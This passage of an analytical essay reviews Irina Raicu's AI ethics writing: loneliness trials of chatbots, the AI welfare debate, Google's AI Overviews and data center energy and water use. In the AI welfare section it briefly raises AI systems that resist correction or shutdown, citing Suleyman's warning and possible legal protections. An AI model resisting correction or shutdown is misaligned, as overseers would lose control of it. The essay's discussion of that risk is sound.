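The largest relevant trial on replacement is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The trial used GPT-4o, the model whose loss upset the users in Raicu's essay. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation.

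By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialized slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so neither change can safely be attributed to the chatbot. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, depended on it more emotionally, and socialized less with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

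This fits Raicu's warning about interacting "for too long". But participants chose how long to chat, and a lonely month may lead someone to chat more. The randomized comparisons are better evidence of cause, and their results were small and mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less dependent on the chatbot, and both differences faded with longer daily use. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion.

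In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day over 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

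A second result bears on the idea that habits carry over. Participants who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a larger impact on their dealings with family and friends. This doesn't clearly support Raicu, because the score measured only the size of the impact, not whether it was good or bad.

The closest evidence for her claim may be an older experiment by Kim and McGill (2023), which Guingrich and Graziano describe. People who watched a video of a robot dancing were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who watched a robot moving objects. The experiment at least concerns how people treat near-strangers, but it used a video and involved no chatbot or long relationship.

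Other studies report that companions reduce loneliness. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group, and participants credited the companionship and the return of a daily routine. The same review lists robot studies that found no significant change. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups, and found no significant reduction in loneliness. The estimate favored the AI systems but was so uncertain that it was compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm. A third review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, rates the evidence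 that companions relieve loneliness as "emerging" at best. According to this review, dependence and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but nobody has measured how common these harms are in the population.

These results don't settle Raicu's question, which is about what people come to expect of each other. The trials measured loneliness, social contact, dependence and people's own reports of how their relationships were going. A man could see his friends as often as before and feel no lonelier, yet have less patience when they are late or dull. Measuring that would take something like her dance class, where an observer could record whether people who had spent months with a companion treated a clumsy partner differently from people who hadn't. Without such a study, the friction argument remains a plausible worry about heavy users, though the three-week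 null result is somewhat reassuring about light use.

### Human welfare and "AI welfare"

Raicu remarks in the dancing essay that chatbots do not feel pain if someone steps on their toes. Some philosophers and AI developers are less sure that this will stay true, or even that it is true now. They study AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests of their own that people should consider.

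In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI and human dignity, which states that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and feel neither joy nor pain. In *Do You Think You Understand AI Consciousness?*, from August, Raicu noted the criticism that the encyclical does not engage with the opposing arguments, and linked to articles on both sides. She also quoted a survey in which 84 percent of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, were men and most were under 30. She hoped the encyclical would bring more kinds of people into the debate.

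A later post on the program's blog, *Internet Ethics*, is headlined "Before Addressing 'AI Welfare,' We Need to Talk More about Human Welfare". Its summary cites the encyclical's phrase about the "silent work of millions of people" in essential but largely unseen activities. The headline gives priority to discussing human welfare but does not deny that AI systems could have interests.

The encyclical's unseen workers include people who label data for AI systems and people who dig and crush minerals for the hardware. Leo Lushombo, a theologian at Santa Clara's Jesuit School of Theology, spoke at the Vatican launch and highlighted the encyclical's passage on children and adolescents who crush these minerals in dangerous conditions. National Catholic Register's *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* cites a *60 Minutes* report that data labelers often earn between $1.50 and $2 an hour.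 They work shifts of up to 20 hours and watch disturbing footage with little or no mental health support.

The case for attention to AI welfare now rests on uncertainty. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a report co-written by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that there is a non-negligible chance that some AI systems will soon matter morally for their own sake, according to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*. If so, people would have duties to them, and it would be better to prepare in advance. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) calls AI welfare an open question worth addressing now that models can plan, relate and pursue goals. The company has since banned abusive behavior toward its models.

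Opponents object to this for different reasons. Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, denies in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs feel anything, and fears that a system trained to think it may deserve rights will be impossible to control. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can settle whether an AI is conscious, because people will always have to interpret the result. *Against AI Welfare* (2025) holds that care should go to living beings first. The sociologist Antonio Casilli comes closest to the blog's headline. In *The Rank Hypocrisy of "AI Welfare"*, he calls the subject a red herring that draws attention away from the data workers who train the systems.

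Human and AI welfare hardly compete for money at present. *Principles for AI Welfare Research* describes its field as extremely neglected, and canceling all of it would not raise data labelers' wages. Attention is scarcer, and a company could be praised for treating its models kindly while its contractors underpay people, which would be another form of ethics washing. Critics can object to the wages, though, without deciding whether chatbots have feelings. A direct conflict would arise if AI systems gained legal protections that limited people's power to correct them or switch them off, but studying AI welfare does not commit anyone to granting those protections.

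If "before" means that people must finish discussing human welfare before they turn to AI welfare, they will never get to AI welfare. The headline is more convincing as a complaint that AI welfare gets too much attention compared with human welfare, since everyone already knows that a person on a 20-hour shift can suffer.

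## Generative AI in everyday products and the data centers behind it

Families can choose whether to bring a talking toy home, but many other AI systems affect people who never chose to use them. Raicu spoke about those people on March 21, 2023, at California state senator Bill Dodd's town hall on AI, and published her opening remarks as *On AI and the Need for Consumer (Consumed?) Protection*. She said that companies and academic researchers had trained many AI models on personal data they had amassed for purposes people never imagined, let alone agreed to.

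A popular slogan called data "the new oil", as if each person owned a well. Raicu thought people were more like sheep that are shorn repeatedly, so she once asked a friend to draw a sheep in a field with an oil well behind it. A sheep can't set the price of its wool or refuse to be shorn, and the people in IBM's Flickr photographs were in roughly the same position. The comparison fails in one respect, because a shorn sheep loses its wool, but a person whose data a company copies still has the data. Any harm depends on what someone later does with the copy.

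Raicu also asked who the "consumers" in consumer protection are. If a bank buys an AI tool to screen loan applications, the bank is the customer. The applicant bought nothing and can't take their business elsewhere, so Raicu suggested that people in this position are less like consumers and "more like the consumed". She recommended five protections from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued in October 2022:

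- People should be safe from dangerous or ineffective systems.
- Algorithms should not discriminate, and designers should build them equitably.
- Systems should have built-in protections against abusive data practices, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to decisions about them.
- People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly fix problems.

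Raicu called these principles "extremely aspirational", and they are even more so now. The Blueprint was guidance without legal force, so nobody could sue under it and no later president had to repeal it. It is now in the National Archives' copy of the Biden White House website. In January 2025, however, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, as Raicu noted in *On AI and Leadership*. That left much of the work to the states. At the town hall, Raicu had said that recent state privacy laws gave citizens some power, and warned that the push for a federal privacy law included pressure to override those state laws.

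### AI Overviews and the missing switch

Raicu wrote again about choice in August 2025, in *From "Surprise and Delight" to "Startle and Dismay"*. Companies used to say they wanted to "surprise and delight" customers when they added features nobody had asked for. Raicu thought they were now startling people by putting generative AI (which produces text, images or other content on request) into familiar products without explaining its limits or providing an easy way to turn it off. She mentioned an event app that booked AI-generated meetings for attendees at random. Her main example was Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the links in many search results.

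When Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, it presented them as a feature of Search, like the knowledge panels that show boxes of facts with some results, so users could not simply turn them off (9to5Google, 2024). At the same time, Google announced a "Web" filter that shows only links. It warned people who had already tried the summaries in Search Labs, its testing program, that leaving the experiment would not remove every AI Overview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* reproduces Google's explanation that it had tested the summaries extensively to learn where generative AI helps most, which is a reason to offer the feature but hardly justifies giving users no way to turn it off.

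AI Overviews carried a warning about errors that was easy to miss. When Raicu searched for "surprise and delight", the line "AI responses may include mistakes" appeared in small gray type at the bottom of a long overview. A link there led to a help page, which linked partway down to an explanation of generative AI's limitations. A hurried reader who stopped after the overview's first sentence would have seen none of this. The help page also said that users could not turn the feature off and recommended the Web filter, which Raicu noted might be hidden under "More".

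Searchers had gained little by late 2026. A June 2026 copy of Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* kept the same wording about the switch. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) offers only workarounds. In November, *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Google had held its position in a statement about schools. Researchers at Australia's ADM+S Centre suggest clicking "Web" or adding "-ai" to the query, though they admit this gets repetitive. The "Web" filter already produces a page without summaries, so the lack of a permanent setting looks like a business decision rather than a technical problem.

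Google has added two other controls. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was rolling out a way for websites to opt out of its AI search features. On November 30, Google announced a setting that lets people keep their Search, Maps and Shopping history while opting out of its use in AI training (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). This setting partly meets the Blueprint's third principle, although people have to find it first. Users still can't turn off the AI summaries in their search results.

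Many companies besides Google promote AI in their products. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 screenshots and descriptions of recent AI additions to 53 apps and programs that had worked without generative AI. AI features filled nearly a third of the toolbar in the note-taking program Notion. Snapchat kept its AI assistant at the top of the list of conversations, where users could not remove it even if they never wrote to it. A user of X needed five steps to stop the company from training AI on their data. The researchers gathered their examples from their own apps, acquaintances and social media, so the collection shows how companies promote AI but not how common each tactic is. They also do not claim that the designers meant any harm.

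The companies can answer that people use these features. Google told investors in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users, and that people were making over 10 percent more searches of the kinds that trigger them. The first figure is weak evidence of demand, because anyone who searches may be counted as a user without wanting the summaries. The second is better evidence, though some of the extra searches could come from people checking or rephrasing a poor answer. Google could also fairly say that no product can have a switch for every feature. But AI Overviews compose new claims, unlike knowledge panels, and a permanent version of an existing filter is a small request.

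### Rushed products and public trust

In *Big Tech Companies are Burning Through Reservoirs of Trust With AI*, an opinion piece for *The Mercury News*, Raicu asked whether generative AI was a "personal productivity tool", as some executives said, or mainly a destroyer of trust in technology companies. She thought the companies exaggerated what their products could do and pushed them on people who did not understand the limits. She also thought the damage spread to government agencies and nonprofits that adopted the same flawed tools. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Chatbots and the new AI*, she had told a reporter that companies were rushing because big ones feared being overtaken by smaller ones, which were taking bigger chances.

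As evidence of the flaws, Beignon and colleagues cite a BBC study in which AI assistants gave inaccurate responses more than half of the time. The BBC asked chatbots about the news, and companies have since replaced the models it tested, so this is not an error rate for AI Overviews today. The ADM+S Centre researchers more usefully distinguish between kinds of questions. A summary may well be right about the height of Uluru, but someone who asks whether the 2032 Olympics will bankrupt Queensland may need to open the links.

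Trust in large technology companies has fallen, but the decline began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. SNS's *Paradise Lost* (2026) cites Gallup polls in which the share of Americans with confidence in these companies dropped from 32 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2025. The newsletter also cites an earlier series of polls, from 2018 to 2021, in which confidence in big technology companies fell more than confidence in any other institution. Generative AI may be using up the trust that was left, as Raicu's image of a reservoir suggests.

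### Careful users or accountable companies?

In February 2024 Raicu advised readers of *The Wall Street Journal* not to put specific health conditions or financial details into a general-purpose chatbot. Most chatbot companies say in their terms of service that employees may read some conversations, and she asked whether an answer that might be wrong anyway was worth the risk (excerpted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Is AI Trustworthy?*, 2024). Yet when Lifewire interviewed her about Lensa, an app that turned users' photographs into AI portraits, she objected to this kind of advice. "Rather than asking individual users to protect themselves", she said in *Your Favorite Photo app Could put Your Privacy at Risk*, society should consider how to hold app-makers accountable for how they acquire data and for the promises in their privacy policies.

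The two positions are compatible, since people can take precautions and still want regulation. A person with a medical question tonight can't wait for a privacy law. But the advice has drawbacks. A company that has published a warning can blame the user who ignored it, and someone who can't afford a doctor may have no reasonable alternative. The advice also protects only those who decide what to type or upload. A friend can put someone else's face into Lensa, and a loan applicant has no say in what the bank enters into its software. Accountability is almost the only protection available to the people Raicu called "the consumed", so the Lensa comment fits her town hall remarks better than the newspaper advice does.

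### From a conference to a question about leadership

The August 2025 essay also raised an environmental complaint. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Taking a Seat at Café AI*, Raicu had already pointed out that people who type a "cute prompt" into ChatGPT don't realize they are using energy, partly because the tools were free at first and gave no indication of their energy use. With AI Overviews, the searcher may not have meant to use generative AI at all.

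In November 2024 the center and Next 10, a California nonprofit that studies the economy and the environment, held a conference called "AI and the Environment: Sustaining the Common Good". Researchers there said that work on "greener" AI could not keep up with demand and that investment in it did not match investment in the models.

Raicu reported this two months later in her essay on leadership. President Trump had just begun withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement and had announced a private investment of up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, mostly data centers. The research firm Gartner was warning that power shortages would constrain 40 percent of existing AI data centers by 2027. Raicu called it "remarkably short-sighted" to build at this pace while ignoring the climate and resisting disclosure. Trump's new order on AI set a goal of American "global AI dominance"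 to promote human flourishing. Raicu noted that the order referred to a definition of artificial intelligence but did not define human flourishing, and she asked what leadership would look like if the goal were the common good.

The essay's practical point is that rescinding federal efforts to get more transparency from developers would make AI's environmental impact harder to measure. Most of Raicu's later work on data centers is about this lack of information. The essay does not say how much AI a country pursuing the common good would build, or which uses it would give up.

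### The 21 percent figure

The August 2025 essay ends with Raicu's search for a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about covering much of the world in data centers. The resulting AI Overview included a line that, according to some sources, AI data centers "could account for 21% of global energy consumption by 2030". Raicu quoted the line and added, "Delighted?"

The figure is almost certainly wrong. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the earlier level, as Beignon and colleagues report. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) That covers all data centers, including those that do no AI work. Electricity is only a part of energy, which also includes the gasoline in cars and the gas in boilers, so the result depends on the total one divides by. With rough annual totals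 for the world, the arithmetic is:

| | World total | 945 TWh as a share | What 21% would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 32,000 TWh | about 3% | about 6,700 TWh |
| All energy, at the point of use | about 125,000 TWh | about 0.8% | about 26,000 TWh |

Taken literally, the line implies that data centers will soon use about 28 times as much as the agency projects, which is close to all the electricity the world used in 2024. Even if the original sentence was meant to refer to electricity, the figure is about seven times too high. Raicu attributed it to the AI Overview and did not vouch for it. But she had just shown her readers where Google hides its warning about mistakes, and she did not apply that warning here. Pointing out the error would have supported her case against AI Overviews better than the figure did.

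Even if data centers use a small share of the world's energy, they can be a large burden on the places where they are built. *Why data centers are important for AI* (Turner Lee and West, 2025) estimates that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and will use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. The International Energy Agency expects them to account for nearly half of the growth in American electricity demand to 2030, according to *The Intersection of Data Center Development, Water Availability, and Environmental Justice* (Stewart-Frey, Guingona and colleagues, 2026).

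### Water in California

Raicu co-authored that study. Next 10 paid for it and published it in May 2026, and Next 10's founder, Noel Perry, made a gift that helped start the Internet Ethics program. Stewart-Frey and colleagues mapped California's data centers and scored locations from 1 to 5 for water scarcity and for social vulnerability, which combines pollution, poverty and the size of the local water system. They looked closely at three existing centers and two planned ones. The site in the city of Santa Clara scored 3.5 for scarcity and 1.8 for vulnerability. The planned desert site in Imperial County scored 5.0 and 3.8, and it would depend almost entirely on the overallocated Colorado River.

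The scores describe places, not data centers. Temperature and rainfall make up three quarters of the scarcity score, so a data center in Imperial County would get a 5.0 whether it used very little water or a great deal. The study shows where heavy water use would hurt most, but it cannot show how much harm data centers have done. The researchers could not determine that because most facilities had no public environmental documents or details of their cooling systems. In Los Angeles County, about 93 percent of facilities had no accessible environmental documentation.

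In her June 2026 post, *When Data Scarcity, Water Scarcity, and Data Center Development Meet*, Raicu wrote that people who oppose data centers are often told they are uninformed, yet the companies best placed to inform them have only recently begun to release figures. Those figures are often company-wide totals, which can hide a serious effect on one town. In *Data Centers Must Disclose how Much Water They're Consuming*, she called for each center to report its cooling system, how much water it consumes and where the water comes from. California's legislature passed a disclosure bill in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and lawmakers were trying again in 2026, according to Next 10's *Data centers are guzzling California's water. We have no idea how much*.

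An appendix to the study applies the Framework's six lenses. The utilitarian section suggests favoring uses that benefit the most people, and contrasts medical research with AI summaries of Zoom meetings and images made for fun. The rights section presents needs on both sides, since patients depend on data centers for their medical records and neighbors may need to drink the water the centers use. Raicu told *The Desert Review* that "we do need data centers" and that the study does not call for an end to building them.

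The study also recommends that individuals choose AI services that disclose their energy and water use, "once more information becomes available". Until companies publish those figures, users cannot compare services on this basis, and people who search with Google get the AI Overview anyway.

### The industry's reply

By the time of the June post, opponents had blocked more than 75 projects. In a national survey reported by WUWM (2026), 62 percent of respondents thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. On November 4, the day after the midterm elections, the trade publication DCD reported that voters across the country had approved local moratoria and limits. Raicu responded with a post on companies' efforts to "reframe the case for AI data centers". Some of the messaging "still has its head in the clouds", according to the post's summary on her blog.

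That effort began before the election. *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025) described technology companies and lobbyists spending millions of dollars on campaigns and on advertisements that present data centers as sources of jobs and growth. Data centers do create construction jobs, and Turner Lee and West report a shortage of electricians to fill them. But much of that work ends when a data center opens, and the building continues to need power and water.

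In *The real reason AI isn't a bubble*, an interview on the website of the public relations firm Gregory Agency, the head of the data center company Flexential says people should blame their power company for rate increases. He says he pays for his own substations and his share of any transmission upgrade, and that the upgrades benefit a grid nobody had touched for decades. Bills in several states would make operators pay for such upgrades. They should cost the industry little if his practice is typical, and they are needed if it isn't.

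The efficiency argument is the strongest of the three. A computer professor writes in FEE's *The Truth About Data Centers* (2026) that data centers use about 0.02 percent of the American water supply and that most future ones will have cooling systems that need very little. A national average doesn't reflect conditions in a town with one stressed aquifer, though better cooling would help there too. But Stewart-Frey and colleagues point out that closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, takes more electricity, and generating electricity can use water.

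Efficiency may also increase total use by making AI cheaper, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Researchers at the AI Now Institute (2025) expect this to happen, and they quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who predicted approvingly that as AI becomes more efficient, "we will see its use skyrocket". Measurements are needed to tell whether the added use outweighs the savings, and for a single town or river those are the meter readings that Raicu wants published. Some companies object that publishing water use would reveal trade secrets, but nobody has yet tested that claim in court.
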